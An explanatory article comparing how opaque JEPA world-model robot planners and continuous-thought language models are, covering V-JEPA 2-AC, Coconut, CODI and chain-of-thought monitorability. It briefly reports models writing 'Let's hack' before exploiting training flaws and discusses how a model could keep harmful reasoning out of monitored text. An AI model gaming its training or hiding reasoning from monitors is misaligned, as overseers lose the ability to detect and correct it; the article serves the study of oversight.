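# JEPA world models that plan in embedding space, and whether they are as opaque as continuous-thought language models

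## What is being compared, and what would make it opaque?

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is a neural network that turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a long vector of learned numbers. It then predicts the vector that a later frame will produce, rather than the frame itself. Yann LeCun proposed the design in 2022. He has since left Meta, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he raised $1 billion for AMI, a company that builds models of this general kind.

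Some language models also now do part of their reasoning in vectors. An ordinary language model writes out its intermediate steps in words, and people who oversee AI systems have come to rely on reading them. A model that reasons in vectors leaves much less to read. A JEPA uses no words at all, which raises the question of whether it is opaque in the same way, and to what degree.

### A robot arm and a sum

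*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that can be given its goal as a photograph, such as one of its gripper already closed around an object. One network converts the current camera frame and the photograph into vectors. A second network takes the current frame's vector and a candidate series of movements and predicts the vector that should result. The software tries many candidates, measures how far each predicted vector is from the photograph's vector, carries out the first movement of the closest series, and then repeats the process with a new camera frame. It never produces an image of the arm in its new position. An engineer who wants to know why the arm moved left can examine the distances and the vectors used to compute them, which contain about 360,000 numbers for each frame.

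The language model example is an arithmetic word problem. If Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, how long does she spend solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus? A model that writes out its steps would print 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) gave the problem to a small model trained not to write out its steps. It fed six vectors back into itself and answered 70. These vectors are called continuous thoughts, a term from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024).

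The encoder is a network that turns a frame x into a vector z = E(x), called the frame's embedding or latent. The predictor is a network that estimates the next embedding, usually from the current one and an action a, in which case its output is P(z, a). Repeatedly feeding the predictor its own output gives a rollout, a sequence of predictions that reaches several steps ahead. Errors can build up during a rollout because each new prediction starts from an earlier one.

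The encoder and predictor together make up a world model. LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, gives the usual definition, which is that a world model takes the current state of the world and an action someone might take, and predicts the state that would follow. Kim's *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) adds that the state must represent a changing world, so a state that represents only a changing computation does not qualify.

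By that test the arm has a world model, while Carmen's six vectors represent progress through a calculation. An engineer can check the arm's prediction by encoding the camera's next frame and comparing the two. No later observation will supply the sudoku subtotal, so someone has to work it out and then look for it in the vectors.

### Predicting features instead of pixels

A generative model outputs the same kind of data it learned from, such as pixels for video or words for text. A JEPA is non-generative because it predicts embeddings instead. A language model with continuous thoughts falls somewhere between the two, because its intermediate steps produce only vectors but its final output is words.

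LeCun's argument for leaving out the pixels rests on a difference between text and video. A language model can give every possible next word a probability because its vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to write down a useful probability distribution over all possible next video frames, and most of what fills a frame does not follow from the frames before it. Assran and colleagues give the example of a ball thrown across a field of grass. A model that predicts pixels must place every blade, although the ball's path may be all that anyone needs. On this view, predicting such detail wastes the network's capacity. LeCun compares leaving it out to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without tracking the position and speed of every molecule.

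When an encoder and a predictor are trained together, they can collapse: the encoder gives every input the same embedding, so the predictor is always right but has learned nothing. The usual remedies are penalties that force embeddings to vary, contrastive training that pushes the embeddings of mismatched pairs apart, and, as in V-JEPA 2, prediction targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that receives no gradient. LeCun's lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) includes several of these.

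The argument from wasted capacity seems sound, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to inspect the result. During training, the embedding drops details that don't help prediction. Kim points out that a state can predict future observations well and still lose distinctions that affect which action is best. For example, registering a hairline crack in a glass may not improve the average prediction, but it matters if a robot is about to hand someone the glass to drink from.

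Rendering pixels makes a world model only partly inspectable. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, surveyed 163 papers that built world models and observed that rendered frames can be inspected directly, whereas joint-embedding models output abstract vectors. Yet only 6 of the 163 offered a way to query an object's state or a physical parameter while the model was running. For example, a person can see a cup on a table in a generated video but can't get its weight from the video. The survey found only five JEPA-style models, partly because it concentrated on generative ones, so its findings apply more to video generators than to JEPAs.

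### Why people want to read a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the text a language model writes while working out an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argues that this text gives overseers an unusual opportunity. An automated monitor can read it and flag a suspicious plan, so that the developer can block the action or investigate. Models have written phrases as plain as "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their training tasks.

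The group gave two reasons to expect the text to be informative. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers as the model computes each word. A result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, though training could change this.

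Korbak and colleagues warned that the text may be an incomplete record of a model's reasoning. A model can keep the incriminating part in its internal activations and write something harmless. Heavy reinforcement learning might make the text less like ordinary English, and some dangerous acts need little reasoning. They also warned that models that reason in a continuous latent space might not need to write out their reasoning, because they can pass vectors back to themselves.

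Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect a given property of a model's behaviour, such as whether an action will cause harm, from what the model exposes. Written reasoning is the standard against which people judge continuous thoughts, and might judge a JEPA, but its monitorability is already weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured two proxies, how much models can do without a chain of thought and how far they can control what goes into it, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale.

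Model architecture became a subject of public dispute in September 2026, when Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, covered reports that OpenAI's Astra model used "recurrent depth", meaning that the network runs some of its layers repeatedly before it outputs a word. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 warning. OpenAI responded that the depth, or longest computation, of its current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

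*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formalizes that measure as opaque serial depth, the longest series of dependent operations a system can perform without passing through a step that people can interpret. The result for a given network depends on which steps count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, for example, drafts a block of text and refines it over many passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on its opaque serial depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if the intermediate drafts don't count as interpretable, and 1.1 times if they do.

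*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a system's training history to decide whether a step counts as interpretable. Roughly, a step counts if the model first learned to produce human-understandable media there, if nobody has since widened the range of possible outputs, and if nobody has changed the model to treat those outputs as some other kind of data. Continuous thoughts fail because they replace a fixed vocabulary with arbitrary vectors. The rule was designed for language models, but a JEPA embedding would presumably fail the first condition, since no stage of the model's training has it imitate anything a person made. A video generator might pass, because images count as human-understandable media. Developers can apply the rule before training starts, but it does not test whether anybody can read a given vector.

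### Four questions about opacity

"Opaque" covers several complaints that can come apart, and it helps to ask about them one at a time.

1. Can a person read the state without tools?
2. Can a trained tool decode it?
3. Does the decoded content track what causes the action?
4. Does it show everything that matters, including what nobody thought to look for?

The easiest test to apply is whether a person can read something without tools. Carmen's written arithmetic passes, and the vectors in both kinds of model fail. Failing is only limited evidence of opacity, because people can't read the data on a hard disk without tools either.

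Decoding requires a way to turn the vector into a form people understand. For language models, the logit lens does this without further training, by applying the model's own output layer to a hidden vector and listing the words that score highest. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe did much the same with the six vectors from Carmen's problem, they found 30, then 40, then 70 at the top of the list at successive points. A JEPA has no output layer for words or pixels, so someone has to train a decoder that generates an image from the embedding, or a probe that estimates one named quantity such as speed. The output of either tool can reflect its own training as well as the embedding, which is a real concern with images. A decoder trained on thousands of kitchens could produce a convincing mug when the embedding holds little more than "something round".

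Information may also be decoded accurately from an embedding without mattering much to the output. For example, an embedding may encode speed clearly even though the planner's choice barely depends on it. Korbak and colleagues suggest testing written reasoning by changing an intermediate step and checking whether the output changes, and the same test can be applied to vectors. On two logic datasets, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that their models almost always gave the same answers with the continuous thoughts removed, so even an accurate decoding of those thoughts would have explained little about the answers.

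Completeness is the hardest of the four to establish. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish the legibility of a chain of thought from its coverage, and a perfectly legible text can still leave out the step that mattered. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' standard is being able to answer any question about an intermediate state, and they recommend stress tests that look for questions people cannot answer even though the information is there. A probe does poorly by this standard because it answers only the question it was built to answer. Text and pictures have an advantage because a reader can notice things they had not planned to look for, such as the phrase "Let's hack" or a child's hand at the edge of a frame.

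How complete the probes need to be depends on the job. A few good probes might be enough for a robot arm in a fenced cell with a short list of known hazards, but they would offer little protection in a family kitchen.

### Two opposite expectations

One argument is that a JEPA planner should be easier to inspect than a language model because its parts are separate. An engineer knows which network makes the predictions and exactly what number the planner minimises, and can swap in a different action to see how the prediction changes. A language model, by contrast, keeps its knowledge, its arithmetic and any plan it has in one network and carries them in the same vectors. The JEPA embedding also represents the physical world, so predictions can be checked against what happens a moment later. LeCun goes further and expects such agents to be controllable and safe by design.

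One might instead expect a JEPA's embeddings to be harder to read than continuous thoughts, because they have no words or pixels behind them, while continuous thoughts developed from language. Hao and colleagues begin with a model that already writes its reasoning and replace the written steps with continuous thoughts in stages. The model's word layer still works on the resulting vectors, even though it isn't trained to do so. JEPA training rewards embeddings for being predictable and for not collapsing, and neither requirement ties a particular number in the vector to anything with a name. Knowing that the arm minimises a distance therefore helps only a little if nobody can say what the distance measures.

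Both arguments look reasonable, and they partly address different questions. The first is strongest on where the plan is located and how to test it, and the second is strongest on what the plan contains. They disagree mainly about whether a JEPA's embeddings encode objects and motions regularly enough for tools to recover them without help from language, which only experiments can settle.

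## How does a JEPA agent plan without generating images of the future?

A JEPA agent plans by searching for actions whose predicted results minimise an explicit cost function, which is why LeCun calls such agents objective-driven. The agent doesn't have to generate images of the future, because the cost is calculated by arithmetic on two lists of numbers. Control engineers have used much the same method, called model predictive control, since at least the 1970s.

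### LeCun's six modules

LeCun presented the design at a Meta event in February 2022 and followed it with a position paper that June. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes an agent with six modules. The robot arm from the previous section has counterparts for most of them. It runs on V-JEPA 2-AC, a version of V-JEPA 2 that takes actions into account.

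| Module | Job in the 2022 proposal | Counterpart in V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from sensors | A video encoder |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts future states | A predictor that gives one future for each action |
| Cost | Combines a fixed "intrinsic" cost with a learned forecast of later costs | Distance from the goal photograph's embedding |
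| Actor | Proposes action sequences and finds the cheapest | A random search, with nothing learned |
| Short-term memory | Stores current and predicted states with their costs | No separate module |
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task in hand | People, who choose the goal photographs and how long to pursue each |

The arm falls furthest short of LeCun's proposal in its cost. In his design, engineers hard-wire an intrinsic cost that training cannot change, covering things like damage to the agent and violations of fixed rules of behaviour. A second part, the critic, learns to predict the future intrinsic cost. V-JEPA 2-AC has neither, so if a movement would knock over a glass, the movement's cost rises only as far as the fallen glass makes the predicted embedding less like the photograph's. The software caps each movement at about 13 cm, but Assran and colleagues set the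 cap because larger movements were unusual in the training data.

Most of the modules that V-JEPA 2-AC lacks had still not been worked out in 2022, when Meta AI acknowledged that LeCun had yet to define how to train the critic, build the configurator or use the memory.

### Training the encoder and the predictor

Training has two stages, and only the second involves a robot. In the first, the encoder learns from 22 million videos and images, over a million hours in all. The software cuts each clip into blocks 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames long, and hides some of them. The encoder, which has about a billion parameters, turns the visible blocks into vectors. A small predictor then receives those vectors, along with markers for the positions of the missing blocks, and outputs a vector for each missing block. Training minimises

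‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

Here x is the clip with blocks hidden, y is the complete clip, and Δ stands for the position markers. Ē is the slowly updated copy of the encoder that supplies the targets, and sg means that it receives no gradient. The double bars with a subscript 1 denote the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries of two vectors. The loss is calculated only for the hidden blocks. If the prediction for a hidden block were (0.2, 0.7) and the target (0.5, 0.6), its loss would be 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

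This training exposes the encoder to many kinds of motion, but the predictor has no input for an action. In the second stage, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million parameters. They used Droid, a public collection of recordings in which people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control. After discarding clips shorter than four seconds, they had just under 62 hours of recordings. These include both successful and failed attempts, and training used no labels for success or for the operator's goal.

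Each training clip has 16 frames, four per second. For every frame, Droid also includes seven numbers that describe the gripper: three for its position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. An action is the change in those seven numbers from one frame to the next. The encoder turns each frame into an embedding, a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in every cell, or 360,448 in total. The predictor estimates the whole grid for the next frame from the embeddings, gripper states and actions so far.

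The predictor's training loss has two parts. The first is called teacher forcing, and it averages the L1 error over the 15 predictions in a clip:

(1/15) Σₖ ‖P(actions, states and embeddings up to frame k) − E(xₖ₊₁)‖₁

For each of these predictions, the predictor receives the true embeddings of all earlier frames. During a rollout, it would have to work from its own slightly wrong outputs, which teacher forcing doesn't train it to do. The second part of the loss therefore trains the predictor on two-step rollouts, in which it predicts the second frame's embedding from the first frame's and then uses that prediction to predict the third frame's. The loss compares the result with the third frame's true embedding.

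An L1 loss can make a predicted embedding omit a less likely outcome. Suppose that after a certain push a cup stays upright six times in ten and tips over four times in ten, and nothing in the camera image shows which will happen. The predictor minimises its average absolute error by outputting the median for each number in the embedding, which here is the upright value. A perfectly trained predictor would therefore output the embedding of an upright cup, and no tool could recover the risk of tipping from that output. A squared-error loss, which some later JEPAs use, would instead give a weighted average of the two embeddings, which may not match any possible scene.

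LeCun's proposal gave the predictor an extra input, a latent variable, that the agent could vary to produce a range of plausible futures from the same action. Huang (2026) points out that existing JEPA planners are largely deterministic and don't represent uncertainty about the future state. This is true of V-JEPA 2-AC. Huang's paper, *VJEPA*, proposes a probabilistic JEPA, which is separate from Meta's V-JEPA models despite the name.

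### Searching for a movement

The encoder turns the goal photograph into an embedding, z_g. The energy of a candidate action a is the L1 distance between the embedding it should lead to and the goal:

energy(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where s and z are the gripper's current state and the current frame's embedding. For one reaching task, Assran and colleagues plotted the energy of every horizontal movement the arm could make. The surface was fairly smooth, with one broad dip. The correct movement was about 10 cm, and the lowest energy was at about 5 cm in the same direction. The arm would have set off the right way and stopped short, which does little harm if it plans again after each movement.

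The software finds a low-energy action with the cross-entropy method, which needs only the predictor's outputs. It draws a batch of random actions from a bell curve, computes the energy of each, and keeps the few with the lowest energy. It then draws the next batch from a new bell curve with the average and spread of those few. After several rounds, the curve has usually narrowed around a good action, though not necessarily the best one.

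We can work through one round by hand with a toy predictor. Suppose an action is a single number a, the predictor outputs z = (a, a/2), and the goal embedding is (1, 0.5). The energy is then |a − 1| + |a/2 − 0.5|. It is lowest at a = 1, but the search has to find that action by sampling. Suppose the first batch contains five actions, drawn from a distribution centred on 0 with a spread of 1.

| Sampled action | Predicted embedding | Energy |
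|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | (−1.0, −0.5) | 3.0 |
| −0.2 | (−0.2, −0.1) | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | (1.5, 0.75) | 0.75 |

The best two actions are 0.8 and 1.5. The next batch comes from a curve centred on their average, 1.15, and its spread shrinks from 1 to 0.35. The new centre overshoots slightly, but its energy would be 0.225, lower than that of any action in the first batch. Another round or two would bring the centre closer to 1.

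V-JEPA 2-AC does the same with actions made up of seven numbers. It draws 800 candidates and keeps the best 10 in each of 10 rounds. It looks only one movement ahead, which Assran and colleagues found was enough for their tasks, and searches again after each movement.

The software therefore makes 8,000 predictions, containing about 2.9 billion numbers in total, to choose each movement. It reduces each prediction to a single distance and displays none of the predictions. The software could log them, but the log might lack the one people would most want to see, which is the prediction for the movement it carries out. That movement is at the centre of the final bell curve and need not be among the 8,000 the software scored, just as 1.15 was not among the five in the toy example. An engineer could get the missing prediction by running the predictor once more.

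### What the arm could do

Assran and colleagues tested the system on Franka arms in two labs that do not appear in Droid, with one ordinary camera and no further training. They compared it with two other systems, both fine-tuned on Droid. Octo, which learned by imitating recordings, maps the camera image and the goal image directly to movements. The team used Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, as a world model with the same search method, but only in the second lab. Each success rate for a single lab comes from 10 trials.

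| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Reach while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | not reported | 60% |
| Reach while holding a box | 70% | 75% | not reported | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
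| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did clearly better than both on most object-handling tasks. The paper describes its advantage as covering every skill, but it tied with Cosmos on grasping a box, where each succeeded in two of ten attempts. Oddly, the arm controlled by V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed a box in 65% of trials but grasped one in only 25%, even though it can't place a box it hasn't grasped. The longer task gave it an extra goal photograph to aim for after the grasp, and perhaps more chances to recover, but with so few trials some of the gap may be luck.

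On one graphics card, V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds to choose a movement. Cosmos needed 4 minutes, even though it considered only 80 candidates per round, a tenth as many. Each prediction therefore took Cosmos about 0.3 seconds and V-JEPA 2-AC about 0.002 seconds, a ratio of 150. Picking up and placing an object took up to 18 movements, which could take Cosmos over an hour. Its slower predictions may also explain part of its lower success, since they left it far fewer candidates to choose from.

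Cosmos generates video through a compressed embedding, and the team measured the distance to the goal in that embedding, as it did for V-JEPA 2-AC. So Cosmos did not plan by examining pictures either. It has a decoder that can turn its predictions into video, but with 800 clips before each movement, a person could in practice check only a sample.

### Where the method breaks down

The arm's performance depended on the camera's position. To predict the result of moving 5 cm forward, the predictor has to infer from the image which way is forward, and the robot's base, the obvious clue, was often out of frame. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one. They later measured the problem by moving the arm at random 200 times for each camera position and using the planner to infer the movement that best explained each pair of frames. The inferred movements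 were off by about 1.6 cm on actual movements of about 5 cm. Most of the error was a rotation that grew almost in proportion to the camera's angle around the table.

In that test, the engineers found and measured a systematic fault without reading an embedding, although they first had to suspect the camera. The result suggested a remedy, which is to rotate every planned movement back by the same angle, but the team didn't apply it in its experiments.

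Looking further ahead is hard because errors accumulate over a rollout and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten options for each movement, there are 100,000 plans of five movements. A one-step search avoids both problems, but it can only make moves that bring the current image closer to the goal image. Picking something up and placing it elsewhere can require moves that do the opposite. If the goal image shows a cup on the far side of the table with the gripper beside it, going back to fetch the cup takes the gripper further from its goal position.

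The team got around this by supplying three goal photographs, which showed the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The arm worked toward the first for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the third for 4, switching automatically. People had worked out the order of the task in advance, and the arm only had to find the movements. Anyone could check the outline of the plan because it consisted of photographs.

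### A smaller model trained in one go

V-JEPA 2-AC needs a huge encoder that somebody has already trained. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained an encoder and a predictor together from raw video, with 15 million parameters between them, in a few hours on one graphics card. Earlier attempts to do this had been unstable. PLDM, the main one, balanced seven loss terms against each other to avoid collapse, whereas LeWorldModel has two:

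‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the squared error of the predicted embedding. The second, SIGReg, prevents collapse by pushing the embeddings in a batch, Z, towards a bell-curve distribution with the same spread in every direction. Testing this directly in 192 dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and checks whether the values along each one follow a bell curve. If an encoder gave every frame the same embedding, the values along each direction would all be identical and the penalty would be large. The weight λ is the only setting that needs much tuning.

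LeWorldModel represents each frame with 192 numbers, nearly 1,900 times fewer than V-JEPA 2-AC, though its simulated scenes are much simpler. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a planner built on a large pretrained image encoder. It did better than both DINO-WM and PLDM on Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position. It did worse than both on the easiest task, moving a dot between two rooms, possibly because a world that simple varies in too few ways to spread naturally across 192 dimensions.

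However fast the predictor runs, each plan still requires many hidden predictions. On Push-T, the search scores 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, and each candidate is a five-step rollout, so one plan takes 45,000 predictions. The agent then carries out all five steps before it plans again. Maes and colleagues report that planning still works only over short horizons, and they suggest trying hierarchical models next.

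### Planning at more than one timescale

LeCun's 2022 proposal already included hierarchical planning. An upper level would plan in large steps, and each state it predicted would become a sub-goal for the level below. Similarly, a cook making crêpes can plan to mix the batter and then heat the pan without deciding how each finger will move.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) applies this to the robot arm. The upper level has its own predictor, trained on frames that are further apart and span up to four seconds. A small network compresses all the movements between two such frames into a "macro-action" of four numbers, which leaves far fewer possibilities to consider. The upper level searches for macro-actions that should lead to the goal photograph. The first embedding it predicts along the way becomes the target for the lower level, an ordinary V-JEPA 2-AC planner.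 Both levels replan at every step.

Given only the final photograph, the ordinary planner failed to pick up and place the object in all 50 trials with a cup and all 50 with a box. The two-level planner succeeded in 70% of the cup trials and 60% of the box trials. On drawer tasks, the ordinary planner succeeded 30% of the time and the two-level planner 70%. Both had the same training data and lower-level design, so the upper level probably explains the difference. The ordinary planner's failure also suggests that much of V-JEPA 2-AC's earlier 80% success rate with a cup depended on the two extra photographs that people supplied.

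The hierarchy removes that work, but it also removes the readable outline. The sub-goals are now predicted embeddings instead of photographs, and seeing one requires a separate decoder that the planner doesn't use. Some failures were near misses, which suggests that a coarse sub-goal can lose detail that the lower level needs.

Both levels of that planner use the same kind of embedding. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each level its own encoder. Each higher level re-encodes the embeddings from the level below and predicts twice as far ahead. In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. A single-level LeWorldModel planner succeeded 18% of the time, and three levels raised that to 73% with less computation. In this maze, the upper levels kept the robot's position but lost much of the detail about its legs, which move too quickly to predict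 far in advance. Losing that detail helps with finding a route, because a planner comparing full embeddings would try to match the position of each leg as well as the robot's location.

The gain came partly from measuring distance in the more abstract embedding and partly from planning in stages. When Zhang and colleagues used that distance in a single-level search, success reached at most 31%. Adding a fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%, and on Push-T even three levels did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough long training examples. On Droid, the hierarchy made plans more accurate, but the team checked those plans against recordings and did not run them on a robot arm.

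### Letting a learned policy suggest the actions

The cross-entropy method starts from random actions, most of which are useless. In tasks that involve a lot of contact, such as hanging a tool on a hook, a small difference in movement can determine whether an action has any effect. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained a policy, a network that suggests actions, alongside the encoder and predictor. The policy learns to turn random noise into action sequences like those in the recordings. To plan, the software samples some sequences from the policy and adjusts each one by gradient descent. It calculates how a slight change to each action would alter the predicted distance to the goal, then changes the action to reduce that distance. A small penalty keeps the result close to what the policy suggested.

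LeWAM raised the success rate on contact-rich tasks from 28.6% with earlier JEPA planning to 89.7%, and on goals 100 steps away from 10.9% to 46.2%. It also produced 52.5 plans per second, compared with 1.62 for LeWorldModel using the cross-entropy method. These planning results all come from simulation.

Results from a different system also called LeWAM, which an NVIDIA group released in the same month, suggest another reason to use a policy. In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that searching over raw actions failed with only about 200 human demonstrations per task. They think the search was exploiting the predictor's mistakes. A search through thousands of candidates will favour any action with an excellent predicted outcome, even if the prediction is wrong and the robot won't get that outcome when it acts. Performance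 improved when they searched instead over the random noise that goes into the policy, so that every candidate was an action the policy had learned to produce.

A learned policy makes a movement harder to explain. With V-JEPA 2-AC, an engineer can say that the arm moved left because that action had about the lowest energy of all those the search tried. With either LeWAM, the search mostly tries actions that resemble those in the recordings, so it may never try a better one. An engineer can still use the energy to explain why the search preferred one suggestion to another, but not why the policy made those suggestions. The policy is a network that maps embeddings directly to actions, with no explicit cost to examine.

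### Making the predictor larger

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, kept the V-JEPA 2-AC approach and scaled it up. They trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot, using a newer frozen encoder, V-JEPA 2.1. The prediction error L fell with training computation C according to

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

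where E is a floor that more computation alone can't get below, and A, α and γ are constants fitted to the data. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models to within about 0.0006 on real robot recordings, where the floor is about 0.2. The largest models were already close to the floor. Training them on rollouts of 10 steps instead of 2 lowered it.

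Models with lower prediction error planned better, so a developer can use recordings to estimate how well a model will plan before connecting it to a robot. As training computation increased, models in a simulated kitchen first learned to move the gripper to a position, then to do so while holding something, then to get around an obstacle, and finally to push an object towards a target. The last skill took about 100 times as much training computation as the first. But prediction error is an average over the whole embedding, so a model with a low error can still be seriously wrong about one small object.

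Given a single photograph of the final state, the 8-billion-parameter model controlled a real Franka arm and grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked them up and placed them in 27%. Zholus and colleagues also ran π0.5, a model that takes a written instruction and outputs movements directly. It picked up and placed objects in 53% of trials but never lifted an object when told to lift one, perhaps because the word "lift" is rare in its training data. Planning with the 8-billion-parameter model takes several seconds on multiple graphics cards.

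The 27% is well below the 60–70% that the two-level planner achieved from a single photograph, but the cameras and test setups differed too much for a direct comparison. The two approaches could presumably be combined, since the predictor at each level of a hierarchy can be large.

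## How does a language model reason in continuous vectors, and how much of that can be read?

A JEPA rollout feeds each predicted embedding back into the predictor. A language model with continuous thoughts similarly feeds the vector from its last layer back into its first layer, where the next word would normally go. Much of the research on this loop starts from Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"), which Hao and colleagues made by changing one step in how a language model generates text.

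### Skipping the word

An ordinary language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into an input vector. It passes that vector through its layers, which produce a final vector h, the last hidden state. A matrix W converts h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a high-scoring token and uses that token's input vector as the next input. Coconut skips the scoring and picking and uses h itself as the next input.

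Picking a token discards much of the information in h. In the small version of GPT-2 that Hao and colleagues used, h contains 768 numbers, which are reduced to one choice from about 50,000 tokens. If two next steps look almost equally promising, h can represent both, but the chosen token represents only one.

A model trained on words can't make good use of h as an input straight away, so training introduces the continuous thoughts in stages. For maths problems, the team used two thoughts in place of each written step. Carmen's crosswords and sudokus would go through these stages:

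| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, answer |
| 1 | Two thoughts, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, answer |
| 2 | Four thoughts, 30 + 40 = 70, answer |
| 3 | Six thoughts, answer |

One more stage removes whatever text is left in longer problems. Throughout, training minimises

−Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | question, thoughts, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where the y's are the tokens that come after the thoughts. The thoughts have no targets of their own. In stage 1, for example, nothing directly rewards the first two thoughts for containing 30. But the last written step starts with 30, and the model can predict that more easily if the number is already in the thoughts. Hao and colleagues point out that this trains a thought to help with the reasoning still to come, which is different from compressing the step it replaced. A thought could therefore end up looking quite unlike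 the missing text.

On GSM8k, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-2 got 42.9% right when it wrote out its steps, 34.1% with six continuous thoughts and 16.5% when it answered immediately. Accuracy was 14.4% when training skipped the stages and used continuous thoughts from the start. The model seems to need written reasoning to learn from, which probably helps explain why its thoughts are partly readable.

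Coconut scored 97.0% on ProsQA, a logic dataset about invented categories, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. To find out why, the team made the model switch to writing after one or two thoughts and recorded how likely it was to name each category next. In one problem, a category called "lempus" had the highest probability after the first thought, at 0.33. After the second thought, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. The team concluded that a thought can hold several branches at once, much like a breadth-first search, which explores every option at one level before going deeper. If so, the top-scoring word would be a poor summary of a thought's contents.

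But the model may be able to get its score without the search. GPT-2 reached 95.5% on ProsQA after the same staged training, with steps removed but no continuous thoughts added to replace them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran a cleaner comparison by training each model to answer immediately, write out its steps or use continuous thoughts, all on the same data. Coconut's thoughts gave no improvement on either of two logic datasets. On arithmetic, the best of four models gained 5.9 percentage points from its thoughts over answering immediately, and two did slightly worse with them. Writing out the steps beat continuous thoughts on arithmetic in all four models, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

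### CODI copies one state from a model that writes

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the stages with a teacher and a student, both played by the same network. As the teacher, the network reads the question followed by written steps. As the student, it reads the question and produces six continuous thoughts. Both then reach the words "The answer is:", and training pulls the student's hidden state at that colon towards the teacher's:

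(1/M) Σₗ |sg(hₗ teacher) − hₗ student|

Here M is the number of layers, l is the layer index, and sg is the stop-gradient also used in V-JEPA 2, so this term moves only the student's state towards the teacher's. The total loss also includes the usual penalties for mispredicting the teacher's text and the student's answer.

The colon is a good place to compare the two because the model has already taken in the reasoning and is about to answer. Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of the teacher's text because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it, and the teacher's state at the colon would then contain little of the earlier working. With the last step left in, GPT-2's accuracy on GSM8k fell from 43.7% to 31.7%. Without the alignment term, it fell to 24.5%. Answering immediately scored 19.1%, so most of CODI's gain over that baseline depends on the alignment term.

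On GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7%, nearly matching the 44.1% that the model achieved with written steps. On Llama 3.2 1B, which is about ten times larger, CODI scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written steps. CODI was also about 2.7 times as fast, and speed is the main reason developers are interested in continuous thoughts.

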